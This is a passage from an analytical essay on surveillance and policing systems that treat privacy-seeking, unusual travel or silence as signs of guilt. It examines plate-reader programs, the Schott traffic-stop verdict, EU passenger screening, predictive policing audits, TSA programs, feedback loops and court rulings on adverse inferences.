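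On October 1, 2026, the US State Department added foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals to its expanded screening, according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). They must now set all their social media profiles to "public" or "open". The announcement does not repeat the wording about evasiveness, so it is unclear whether officers must still treat a missing online presence as evasive. The Express Tribune's *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026) reported that a spokesperson defended the plan as a way to ensure that applicants are eligible under US law.

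The list also includes visas for witnesses, informants and victims of crime. A woman who has escaped a trafficker has more reason than almost anyone to keep her accounts private.

### When abstention really is concealment

Some people do go without phones, or switch them off, to hide serious crimes. Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was worth about $1 million but had no telephone or internet connection, which helped convince American officials that somebody important was hiding there. Bryan Kohberger murdered four students in Idaho in November 2022. His phone stopped contacting the network about an hour before the murders and reconnected soon after.

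Investigators in both cases started with other evidence, which made the lack of phone activity useful. American intelligence officers found the house by tracking a courier, and its lack of a phone line was odd because the owners could easily have afforded one. The FBI identified Kohberger by comparing DNA from a knife sheath at the scene with genealogy records, and his car and phone records then supported the case against him.

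A made-up burglary shows how much such details matter. Suppose a city has 100,000 phones, and one burglar switches his off from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m.

| What the police look for | Harmless people who match | Chance that a match is the burglar |
|---|---|---|
| Phone off at 3 a.m. | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Phone normally on at that hour, but off from 2 to 4 that night | 150 | 0.7% |
| The same, and a car like the one on camera, which 1 in 100 people drive | 1.5 | 40% |

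Comparing each person's phone use with their usual pattern excludes everyone who always switches off at night. Matching the times to a known crime excludes most of the rest, and the car is independent evidence. Investigators could also check whether the phones of several people who know each other went offline at the same time, although this would also happen if friends went to the cinema. They should look for innocent explanations, such as a power cut or, as in Holm's case, a suspect's knowledge that the police were watching.

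A system that searches for future threats has no known crime to compare with the time a phone was off, so it can't make the most useful of these checks. It can still compare people with their own past behavior, but people's habits change when they lose a job, fall ill or get scared.

### People who are poor, old or offline

Comparing people's phone use with their own past use still flags those who give up a phone because they cannot afford it. The Xinjiang category covered people who had stopped using smartphones. That is narrower than everyone without one, but it includes anyone whose phone broke and who could not afford another.

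Suppose a town has 20,000 residents over 65, a quarter of whom have no smartphone, and 80,000 younger adults, 3 percent of whom have none. The town also has 100 threats, all younger adults, ten of whom have no smartphone. A system that flags everyone without a smartphone would flag those ten threats and about 7,400 harmless people, 5,000 of them over 65. Threats would be only about 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as harmless people, so this likelihood ratio makes the flag nearly worthless. Considering only younger adults would raise the ratio to about 3.3, but the system would still flag about 2,400 harmless people, many of whom may have no smartphone because they are poor.

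An agency could reduce the harm by treating a missing phone as unknown rather than as a bad sign, as Leemann and colleagues' training method does with unanswered questions. Some people without phones would then need another way to show who they are or where they have been, such as a paper record or an interview. These alternatives take staff time, while treating a missing phone as suspicious takes very little.

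## Unusual travel

Cameras that read license plates can record the movements of drivers who leave their phones at home. US Border Patrol's program is the best-documented case of officials using such records to decide who looks suspicious.

### How a trip becomes "abnormal"

Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials who had direct knowledge of the program. They found that Border Patrol combines reads from its own cameras with reads from the Drug Enforcement Administration's national network, private companies and local police. Federal grants pay for many of the local cameras. One grant program, Operation Stonegarden, paid out $342 million over four years for surveillance equipment and police overtime, and Congress has allocated $450 million for the program over the next four. The cameras extend far inland, including to the areas around Phoenix and Detroit.

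Border Patrol chose its own criteria for suspicious driving, which include taking back roads, driving a rental car and making short trips to the border region. In a budget request, CBP wrote that its system compares plates with lists of wanted vehicles and also helps with "identifying travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". Unlike plate matching, which needs only an accurate list, identifying suspicious patterns requires a theory of how criminals drive.

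A monitoring system might flag a drive around a checkpoint, as in this invented example. A highway leading north from the border has a camera 20 miles before a checkpoint, one at the checkpoint and one 20 miles beyond it. The first camera reads a plate at 9:00 and the last reads it at 10:10, but the checkpoint camera never reads it. The direct drive takes 40 minutes. The missing read and the extra half hour both suggest that the driver went around the checkpoint.

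A vehicle may be missing from a checkpoint's records because the camera failed to read its plate. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day pass through the checkpoint, the camera misses 5 percent of them, and another 50 vehicles take back roads. The records will then have 550 gaps, 500 of them caused by camera errors. Comparing travel times would rule out many of these errors, but not those where the driver stopped along the way. Most of the 50 drivers who did take back roads may live on a ranch along the route, be visiting someone who does, or dislike being questioned by federal agents on a drive inside their own country.

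A short trip is easier to measure. The software can calculate the time between a car's last plate read heading south and its first heading north, and flag anything under, say, 24 hours. This rule would flag both a courier who drops off a load and goes home and a Texan who crosses into Mexico for cheap dental work and drives back the same afternoon.

A former Border Patrol official defended the method by comparing it to how agents had always developed hunches about smugglers' routes and then found a legal reason to pull a driver over. But an agent parked beside a road can have hunches only about the cars that pass. The camera network monitors millions of drivers, so a hunch that is wrong about even a tiny share of them affects many people.

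### How often the patterns are right

The public evidence on accuracy consists of two former officials' recollections. One, who had worked on pattern detection in California, told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. The other, from a different part of the border, knew of no successful seizure or arrest based solely on plate patterns.

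Both may be right, since the first agent may have combined the patterns with other information. An 85 percent success rate would be extraordinary for a travel pattern alone. If one vehicle in 1,000 on a road carries contraband, the pattern would have to be about 5,700 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers to reach that rate. An agent who also knew that a car's owner had a smuggling conviction might well reach it, but the plate reads would account for only part of the success.

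For comparison, Texas police carried out searches in 379,680 stops in 2022 and found contraband less than half the time, according to *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search* by the Institute for Justice, the nonprofit law firm that represents Alek Schott. Police made those searches for many reasons, so the figure is only a rough benchmark.

### What disguised stops hide

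Agencies could settle the question by recording every tip and what came of it, but "whisper" and "wall" stops make this difficult. If a deputy pulls over a car on a tip and finds nothing, the driver leaves with a warning about a lane change, and the paperwork may never mention the tip. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledges a tip without revealing much about it. Former officials said Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden cameras. Without a record of failed tips, an agency cannot find out which patterns are useless. A system that learns only from successful stops will assign more confidence to all of them.

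CBP also told cities and counties in Texas and Arizona to withhold records from the reporters. In Texas, it argued that disclosure would help people "avoid detection". This is a fair concern, but the secrecy also covers matters that have little to do with the criteria. CBP wrote in 2017 that it would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended. When an Associated Press photographer visited more than two dozen permitted camera sites in Arizona in October 2025, most of the equipment was still there.

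Officials also protected their own privacy. One participant in a group chat between Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies turned on disappearing messages, and Babb deleted the chat from his phone, although Schott's lawyers recovered some of it. The officials may have had sound operational reasons, but prosecutors in the Prairieland case stressed the same kind of feature when arguing that protesters were guilty. Deletion by officials can be a better basis for an adverse inference than deletion by private citizens, because officials often have a legal duty to keep records and private citizens usually do not.

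### The stop of Alek Schott

Schott works for his father's company, which sells products to pipeline companies, and regularly drives from Houston to the oil fields of south Texas. In March 2022 he drove to Carrizo Springs and stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the border. The next morning a female colleague met him there, and they drove together to a business meeting.

Federal agents knew all of this, according to court records that Tau and Burke read. *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) reported that Schott attracted suspicion because of his route, his direction of travel and a woman he dropped off at a hotel. The tip reached the Bexar County sheriff's deputies through a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway. Babb said the tip came from a man he knew only as "Kiki", who he believed worked at a federal intelligence-sharing center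 in Laredo.

The trip was routine for Schott, so a system that compared it with his own earlier trips should have found little to flag. The tipster was probably comparing him with other drivers, or with an idea of how smugglers travel. Overnight business trips are not unusual in a region with one of the world's largest oil fields.

Babb stopped Schott on Interstate 35 on March 16 and said that he had drifted over the line at the edge of the road. Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had not. Babb had him sit in the patrol car, explained that he was looking for smugglers and did not write tickets, and asked about drugs and cash. When Schott refused to let him search the truck, Babb called for a drug-sniffing dog. He told Schott that he had seemed nervous and had given few details about his trip. Schott's reticence had become a reason for suspicion, in addition to his travel pattern.

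Body camera footage shows the dog's handler gesturing upward just before the dog jumped at the truck. The officers treated the jump as an alert, searched the truck for about 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb reassured Schott that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the unit's searches find nothing. Babb was trying to calm an angry driver, so the remark is poor evidence of an exact rate, but it is hard to reconcile with a program that is right 85 percent of the time.

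Schott complained to the sheriff's internal affairs department. The investigator had not watched the patrol car video when she first spoke with him, and more than three months after the stop he was still asking whether she had obtained it, according to emails filed as *Exhibit 42* (Schott 2025). Internal affairs found no policy violation. Reason reported that the department told him to file a lawsuit if he didn't like how it worked, and he sued in June 2023.

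Without his dashboard camera, the dispute about the lane would have been his word against a deputy's. Someone who avoids recording devices would have had much more trouble proving that the stop was unlawful.

### What the jury decided

On September 28, 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, a federal jury in San Antonio found Bexar County liable for violating Schott's Fourth Amendment rights and awarded him $76, a dollar for each minute of the stop. Fox (2026), in *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*, called the verdict "an indictment of the modern mass surveillance dragnet". Reason's headline described the program as "struck down" by the lawsuit, and the Institute for Justice published *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026).

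The verdict was narrower, centering on evidence that the traffic violation had not occurred and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to Putman (2026) in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. The second point mattered because a county is liable under federal civil rights law only when its own policy or custom caused the rights violation. It also suggests that the problem went beyond the deputy who stopped Schott and that other drivers had similar experiences.

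The jury did not decide whether Border Patrol may photograph plates, keep movement histories or flag unusual trips. The lawsuit was against local officials and the county, not the federal government. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) did ask for an order requiring an agency to end a program, but only a judge can grant that, not a jury.

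The false traffic violation was central because American police may stop a driver for a real violation even when their purpose is to investigate something else. If Schott had drifted over the line, the initial stop would probably have been lawful, even with the same surveillance, tip and motive. He could still have challenged the hour that followed, since officers need a separate reason to prolong a stop. Babb testified that the traffic code offers "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for", so a deputy who waited for a real violation could act on the same kind of tip and leave the driver with a much weaker case.

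No appeal had been reported by early December 2026, though the county may have filed one without attracting coverage. The deadline to appeal runs from the court's final judgment rather than the verdict, and post-trial motions can extend it.

In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), another federal court ruled on the cameras themselves, after two Virginia residents argued that Norfolk's widespread use of plate readers was unconstitutional. The judge sided with the city, which had more than 170 cameras, and the residents said they would appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026). The ruling does not bind courts in Texas, and because it concerned photographing vehicles, it leaves open how much suspicion an odd route can justify.

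### Flock Safety's search tools

Local police can now buy searches for travel patterns from private companies. Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers to police departments across the United States, announced Multi-State Insights in February 2025. The feature alerts police when "suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) describes two related tools, one that finds vehicles often recorded together and one that finds vehicles recorded in several chosen places. In August 2026 Flock was also testing an assistant that would let officers search by behavior without starting with a plate.

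Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that these tools generate suspicion instead of helping police follow up suspicion they already have. He points out that the public knows nothing about the algorithms' logic, training data or error rates. A model trained on past criminal records might also treat living in a heavily policed neighborhood as suspicious.

His objection doesn't apply equally to every tool. Flock's announcement refers to "suspect vehicles", so the multi-state alerts may cover only cars that police already want for some other reason, though the wording is ambiguous. If so, they create much less new suspicion than an alert about any car that crosses state lines.

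Searching for vehicles seen at several places can be very useful after a crime. Suppose a burglar breaks into three shops on different nights in a city with 500,000 vehicles, and 2,000 vehicles pass each shop around the time of the burglary. If their journeys were unrelated, fewer than one vehicle would be expected to pass all three by chance, so a match would be a strong lead. But if the shops are on the same highway and 300 night workers drive home along it, the search will return all 300. A match would be even weaker evidence if police used the tool without a known crime, because many commuters appear in the same several places every week.

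Flock generally answers its critics by saying that its cameras take still pictures of vehicles on public roads and that it deletes the pictures after 30 days by default. Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) calls the Norfolk decision "a clear and definitive legal win." A spokesperson told Tau and Burke that Flock had paused its pilot programs with CBP "for now" and that agencies could search for vehicles wanted in connection with a crime. Border Patrol, part of CBP, had previously had access to at least 1,600 Flock readers in 22 states.

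Some politicians have turned against Flock. On August 28, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott banned state agencies from spending public money on the company's cameras, according to *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) by the digital rights group EFF. ALPRs are automated license plate readers. The ban covers only one supplier and doesn't affect the cameras that Border Patrol owns.

### Screening air passengers in the EU

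The European Union has published figures that can be used to check how often such flags are wrong in air travel. Under a 2016 law, the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The data includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. The unit's software checks this data against databases, such as lists of wanted people, and against criteria that officials set in advance.

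The criteria describe a kind of journey rather than a named person. For example, officials might look for passengers who fly a route that drug couriers use, buy their ticket in cash the day before departure and check no baggage. The directive forbids criteria based on race, religion, political opinions or health, and an official must review every match before the unit passes it on. The EU's highest court has since ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria by themselves. The United States had a similar program, Quiet Skies, which sent air marshals to watch selected passengers.

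According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019. After reviewing the flags, officials referred 0.11 percent of passengers to the police or other authorities, so about 81 percent of the flags were false positives. The EU's highest court said in 2022 that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

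The true share is probably higher, because being passed on only means that an official thought someone else should take a closer look, and some of those 1,100 people were presumably harmless. National figures can also look much worse. In the first months of Germany's system, only 277 of the software's 94,098 matches survived review, so 99.7 percent were wrong. One likely reason is that bookings often lack a date of birth, so a person with a common name can match someone else's entry on a list.

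The figures also combine matches against databases with matches against criteria. Someone on a wanted list may not have traveled in an unusual way. The overall error rate therefore doesn't measure how well the travel criteria work, and they could be far less accurate than the lists.

Defenders can point out that the system cleared more than 99 percent of passengers without any official looking at them, and that a desk review is much less harmful than a roadside stop. But at the 2019 rates, the system would still wrongly flag 2.4 million of every 500 million passengers.

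### Ordinary reasons for unusual trips

Work, family life or medical care can make some people look like the smugglers these systems are meant to find. A nurse who works nights drives on empty roads when most cars are parked. A man caring for his father may drive 200 miles and return the same evening, and divorced parents may meet halfway between their homes every other Friday to hand over the children. A patient may cross several states to see a specialist. Union organizers who travel to meetings in three cars will appear as vehicles that often move together.

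Reporters are especially likely to match several criteria at once. A journalist covering smuggling might rent a car, spend one night near the border, take the roads that smugglers take and meet people the police are already watching. Ahmad Zaidan's phone records put him near the top of SKYNET's ranking for a similar reason.

Agents sometimes have information that could clear such people. The group chats that Tau and Burke obtained show that Border Patrol could tell whether a car was a rental and whether its driver worked for a rideshare service. Knowing about the job would explain a rideshare driver's odd routes. Comparing drivers with their own past travel would also help the nurse, but not the man whose father had a stroke last week.

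Otherwise, drivers have to explain themselves at the roadside. For some, this means giving up the privacy they were protecting. The patient has to reveal an illness, the organizers have to say whom they were meeting, and the reporter has to choose between exposing a source and looking evasive.

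## What audits of police risk scoring have found

Nobody outside Border Patrol can check how often its travel flags are right, but inspectors and researchers have examined other systems that police and airport security officers used to pick out people or places. Their findings show how those systems performed, but they are only indirect evidence about privacy-seeking, because none of the systems was designed mainly to detect it.

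To measure how often flags are right, auditors need to know what happened to both the people the system flagged and those it didn't. To judge whether crime fell, they need similar people or places where police did not use the scores. To compare errors between groups, they need the true outcomes for members of each group. To find out whether officers followed the scores, they need a log of what officers did after seeing them. Gaps in these records limited nearly every audit.

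### Whom the scores picked out

In 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at especially high risk of gun violence. A computer model had scored people by their links to homicide victims. It counted how many of the people arrested with them had later been killed, and how many victims had been arrested with one of those same people. Officials then adjusted the list by hand.

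*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, followed the people on Chicago's Strategic Subject List for a year. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims in that time were on the list. People on the list were about 233 times as likely to be killed as Chicagoans without a criminal record, but because homicide is rare, only 0.7 percent of them were killed. The developers reported better results for a later version, with 29 percent of the 400 people it ranked highest involved in gun violence within 18 months.

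The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that no outsider had checked that claim. RAND had evaluated the first version, but when RAND published its results, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions two through five.

By 2018, nearly 400,000 people had a score. The model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offense, but not shooting victims with no arrests. It also counted arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges. The department did not update the scores for nearly two and a half years, so they did not reflect anything people had done in the meantime. The department ended the program in November 2019 but told the inspector general that it might develop similar ones.

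In its LASER program, the Los Angeles Police Department used a points system to choose "Chronic Offenders." People got five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, a handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points.

*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, found that the department's list for identifying violent offenders often did not fit that purpose. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points, apparently because some areas took names from officers instead of calculating scores. Of the 255 people with detailed points available, 44 percent had one arrest for violent crime or none. The department replied that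 areas had adapted the program to their own needs, and the inspector general found some of the areas' reasons compelling. The department had already suspended the list in August 2018, and it proposed dropping gang membership and police contacts from the criteria and letting people appeal.

The inspector general also compared the list with the people arrested for serious violent crimes. Latinos made up 53 percent of the active list and 49 percent of those arrested, while Black people made up 31 percent of the list and 34 percent of those arrested. This suggests the list was about as skewed as the department's arrests. The comparison doesn't measure errors by group, because some arrests may be mistaken and police do not catch every offender.

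Other software predicts where crime will happen. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that place during the same shift. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, were correct.

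Police learn of less than half of all violent and property crimes, so the true success rate may have been about twice as high, which is still under 1 percent. The software also made far too many predictions, averaging about 80 a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day. Even if it had predicted every reported crime, with one correct prediction for each, at least 58 of its predictions would have been wrong on an average day. Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's requests for comment.

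### Whether crime fell

Chicago's homicides fell by about four a month after the police department introduced its list. Saunders and colleagues tested whether the list was responsible by pretending it had started in other months. They found similar drops for months before the list existed, so the fall was probably part of an earlier trend. People on the list were also no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it.

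The LASER program's research partner reported that homicides at its first site fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The inspector general looked at 13 areas in 2017 and 2018 and found mixed results. Violent crime fell by 5 percent in the zones where the program increased patrols and by 4 percent in the rest of those areas. In six of the 13 areas, the zones did the same as or worse than their surroundings. The patrol records were also unreliable because three zones contained police stations, and the system counted cars parked there as patrols. Parked cars accounted for up to a third of the recorded time.

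The most favorable result comes from a controlled trial of PredPol in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Crime was almost twice as likely at the locations the algorithm chose as at those police analysts chose. Patrols sent to the algorithm's locations cut crime by 7.4 percent, about twice as much as patrols sent to the analysts' locations. A second study of the Los Angeles part of the trial found no significant change in the share of arrests that involved minorities. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that the software's developers had co-written the first study, and that a trial of a different program did not reduce property crime.

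The results of the trial and the Plainfield check are compatible. The trial compared software with human analysts, and software can forecast twice as well as analysts and still be wrong almost every time.

### What officers did with the scores

Chicago's police commanders received the list with almost no instructions for using it. RAND researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's crime meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. Over the following year, those people were 39 percent more likely than a matched group to have a recorded contact with the police.

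People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on only nine arrests. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. The researchers thought this may have "improved justice by identifying more perpetrators", but if some of the arrests were mistaken, the list caused those mistakes. The researchers could not tell whether the people listed had committed more shootings, but saw little sign of it.

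Some officers misunderstood the scores. One Chicago commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, although police had confirmed this for only 16 percent. The department put scores in arrest reports and sometimes sent them to prosecutors, but senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. In Los Angeles, the approved bulletins warned officers that being on the list was not grounds for a stop. One area's bulletins instead told them to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

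Other officers hardly used the predictions. In Los Angeles, 74 percent of visits to PredPol locations lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. Plainfield's officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even these visits were coincidences. Having so few visits made it possible to check the predictions' accuracy, because an officer's presence may deter the predicted crime. Plainfield was the only city to provide enough patrol data for this check, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

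The neglect left Saunders and colleagues unable to tell whether the Chicago program failed to reduce crime because its predictions were bad or because nobody acted on them sensibly.

### Looking for people with something to hide

The audits most relevant to privacy-seeking come from airports. In 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, began training officers to look for behavior that suggests stress, fear or deception. The program had cost about $900 million by 2013.

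*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the available evidence did not support using behavioral signs to identify dangerous passengers. The report drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies of how well people detect deception. On average, people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If officers did equally well with liars and truthful people, they would flag liars only about 1.2 times as often as truthful people. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective.

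The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, disagreed with this analysis. Its own 2011 study had found that the officers identified high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents, more often than random selection did. GAO replied that the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, which could have affected how they screened them.

TSA later cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that 175 of these sources were not valid evidence for any particular sign, which left 28 of the 36 signs without valid support. This does not prove that those signs are useless, but TSA had used them for a decade to choose people for extra screening. It ended the separate program in the 2017 fiscal year and moved the officers to ordinary checkpoints.

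TSA's Quiet Skies program used travel patterns to choose passengers for air marshals to watch. Airlines marked these passengers' boarding passes for extra screening, and the marshals took notes on their behavior. The program covered people who were not on the terrorist watch list and had broken no laws.

The air marshals' checklist is a rare example of an agency recording avoidance as a sign of danger. One section, headed "abnormally aware of surroundings", listed changing direction or stopping while walking through the airport, and changing clothes to alter one's appearance. A writer for The Points Guy, a travel website, reported doing five of the section's six behaviors on almost every trip to the airport. A person might do these things to lose a follower, or because they are looking for a bathroom or have spilled coffee on a shirt.

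In 2020, the DHS inspector general found that TSA had not planned or managed Quiet Skies well enough to meet its goal and had no procedures for measuring whether the program worked. Software errors in 2017 and 2018 also kept people on the list long after TSA had stopped considering them a risk (Los Angeles Times, *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds*, 2020).

TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, replied that 58 of the travelers selected between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the watch list as known or suspected terrorists. He said this meant that the program's selections were about 30 times as likely as a random passenger to be a real high risk. That ratio is worth taking seriously, but he did not say how many people the program had selected, so the share later added to the list can't be calculated. As with SKYNET's results, the figure also measures agreement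 with official suspicions, and the marshals' notes may have contributed to some of those suspicions.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. Her department said the program had cost $200 million a year without stopping a single attack and that officials had used it against political opponents, according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement that Noem was "lying" about the program's politicization. The House Oversight Committee asked for more documents.

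The cost figure is more informative than the lack of foiled attacks, because attacks on aircraft are so rare that even a good program might never stop one. If Quiet Skies cost $200 million in each of the six years that Pekoske's figures cover, TSA spent about $20 million for every traveler who was later added to the watch list.

### Feedback loops

An audit can also mislead if it relies on records that police create. In a feedback loop, officers look where a system's flags direct them, and what they find goes back into the system.

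LASER's rules contained a feedback loop. Police contacts added points, more points meant a higher place on the list, and a higher place could send more officers to make contact. Several people on the list had between 20 and 45 recorded contacts, and 45 contacts would earn as many points as nine arrests for violent crime. Avoiding the police would have lowered a person's score, whereas a system that counts avoidance as suspicious would raise it.

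Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated a feedback loop with real data in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. A national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighborhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighborhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the predicted risk of crime rose steadily in the places it was already targeting.

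This was a simulation, and drug crime is an especially bad case because police mostly record it where they look for it. Los Angeles used PredPol for car theft and theft from cars, which police usually learn about from the victims.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models patrol decisions as an urn with balls of two colors, one for each of two neighborhoods. Every day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching neighborhood. If they find a crime, they add a ball of that color. If a patrol finds crime on 11 percent of days in one neighborhood and 10 percent in the other, the first neighborhood's share of patrols approaches 100 percent over time, although a proportionate split would give it about 52 percent.

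They propose giving less weight to crimes found where police were already likely to be. If the first neighborhood gets 80 percent of the patrols, the police add a ball for 20 percent of the crimes they find there and 80 percent of those they find in the other. On an average day they then add 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.0176 balls for the first and 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.016 for the second, a ratio of 11 to 10, which matches the ratio of their crime rates.

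If police search only one of two identical groups, their records can make that group look more criminal. Suppose that 5 percent of the people in both East Town and West Town carry something illegal. In one year, police search 1,000 people in East Town and find 50 offenders, and search nobody in West Town. A system that assigns searches according to past finds will send every officer to East Town again. After five years at this rate, the records will show 250 offenders in East Town and none in West Town. The system will get a perfect score on an audit that checks only whether offenders turn up where it predicted.

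The same thing can happen to people whom police search because they seem to be hiding. Suppose that 11,000 drivers use a road and 1,000 of them avoid a checkpoint. In each group, 2 percent are smugglers, so avoiding the checkpoint is not evidence of smuggling. But the police think it is, and they search half of the avoiders and only 1 percent of the others.

| | Drivers | Smugglers | Searched | Smugglers caught | Caught per 100 searches |
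|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the checkpoint | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| Drive through it | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

Ten of the 12 smugglers in the police records, or 83 percent, avoided the checkpoint, compared with 9 percent of all drivers. An analyst who compared these figures would calculate a likelihood ratio of about nine, although the true ratio is one. If the police then search only avoiders, every smuggler they catch the next year will be an avoider. The mistake shows in the last column, where searches of both groups succeed equally often. But an agency can calculate these success rates only if it records the searches that found nothing and keeps searching some people who did not seem to be hiding.

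A second feedback loop may come from how people respond to police stops. Joh suggests that people avoid the police partly because they feel targeted. If so, when a system flags harmless people for avoiding the police and officers then stop them more often, those people have another reason to avoid the police, and the system will flag them again. None of these audits measured whether this happens.

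### What a test of avoidance would need

These audits also did not measure how much avoidance alone adds to a score. GAO assessed the research behind individual signs of stress and deception, but not whether each sign had led to the right passengers.

A proper test would start with a log of every flag, the features that caused it, and what officers found, if anything. Officers would also need to check a randomly chosen comparison group in the same way, without knowing who was flagged. Analysts could then compare how often people who avoid monitoring and other people were offenders, and run the scoring system with and without the avoidance feature to see whether it improves the flags. They would have to repeat this for separate groups, because the strength of the evidence can vary between them.

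A stronger signal takes fewer checks to detect. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary drivers is a smuggler. If avoiders were 18 times as likely to be smugglers, checking roughly 500 drivers from each group would probably reveal the difference. If they were only twice as likely, it would take about 23,500 from each group. An agency that says avoidance is a strong sign of smuggling should therefore be able to prove it with fairly few checks.

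Searching random drivers on a highway would be unlawful in the United States, but officers at official border crossings may inspect vehicles without any suspicion. CBP could choose some of those vehicles at random and compare what inspectors find with its records of who had driven around checkpoints inside the country. This would miss smugglers who never use an official crossing, and the inspections would delay drivers, but random selection would not single out people who avoid cameras.

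## What courts infer from silence, refusal, flight and missing evidence

Courts had to decide when silence, refusal, flight or missing evidence may count against a person long before any agency had scoring software. They seldom knew how often innocent people stay silent or flee, so they could not calculate a likelihood ratio. Instead, they relied on conditions such as whether anyone had asked the person a question and whether other evidence already implicated them.

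### Silence

In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the US Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the prosecutor and the judge had commented to the jury on the defendant's silence. Witnesses had placed him with the victim on the evening she died, and he did not testify about whether he was guilty. The prosecutor listed things that only the defendant could know and told the jurors he had "not seen fit to take the stand and deny or explain" them. The judge said they could treat his silence as a sign that the evidence was true. The Court held that such comments violated the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination because they penalized the use of that right "by making its assertion costly".

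The justices also doubted that silence means guilt. Quoting an 1893 decision, they noted that an honest person may be too timid or nervous to testify well. A defendant may also stay off the stand to keep the jury from hearing about old convictions. The Court accepted that jurors might draw their own conclusions from silence, but considered it a different matter for a judge to turn silence into evidence. The same distinction applies to risk scores. An officer may privately distrust evasive drivers, as a juror may distrust a silent defendant, but an agency that adds points for evasion makes that distrust official.

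Two justices dissented. Potter Stewart wrote that any pressure on the defendant came from his own choice not to testify and had little in common with the threats of prison and mutilation that led to the Fifth Amendment. A later law review article, *The Fifth Amendment and the Inference of Guilt from Silence*, called *Griffin* an "aberration" because the Court had not examined how heavy the burden on defendants was. The objection is fair because a prosecutor's remark may add little if jurors already distrust silent defendants.

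The law protects silence much less outside criminal trials. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Rhode Island prisoner accused of inciting a disturbance. The prison's disciplinary board told him he could stay silent but that it would hold his silence against him. He said nothing and got 30 days in "punitive segregation". The Court upheld the punishment, partly because state law required substantial evidence and silence alone would not have been enough. Justice Brennan, dissenting on this point, thought any substantial penalty for silence violated the Fifth Amendment.

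*Legal Consequences of Asserting the Fifth Amendment in Non-criminal Cases* describes *Baxter* as the leading case on adverse inferences in any proceeding other than a criminal trial or sentencing. An agency that holds evasion against travelers or visa applicants would therefore probably cite it. But the prisoner in *Baxter* knew the charge, had received the reports against him the day before, and faced the people judging him.

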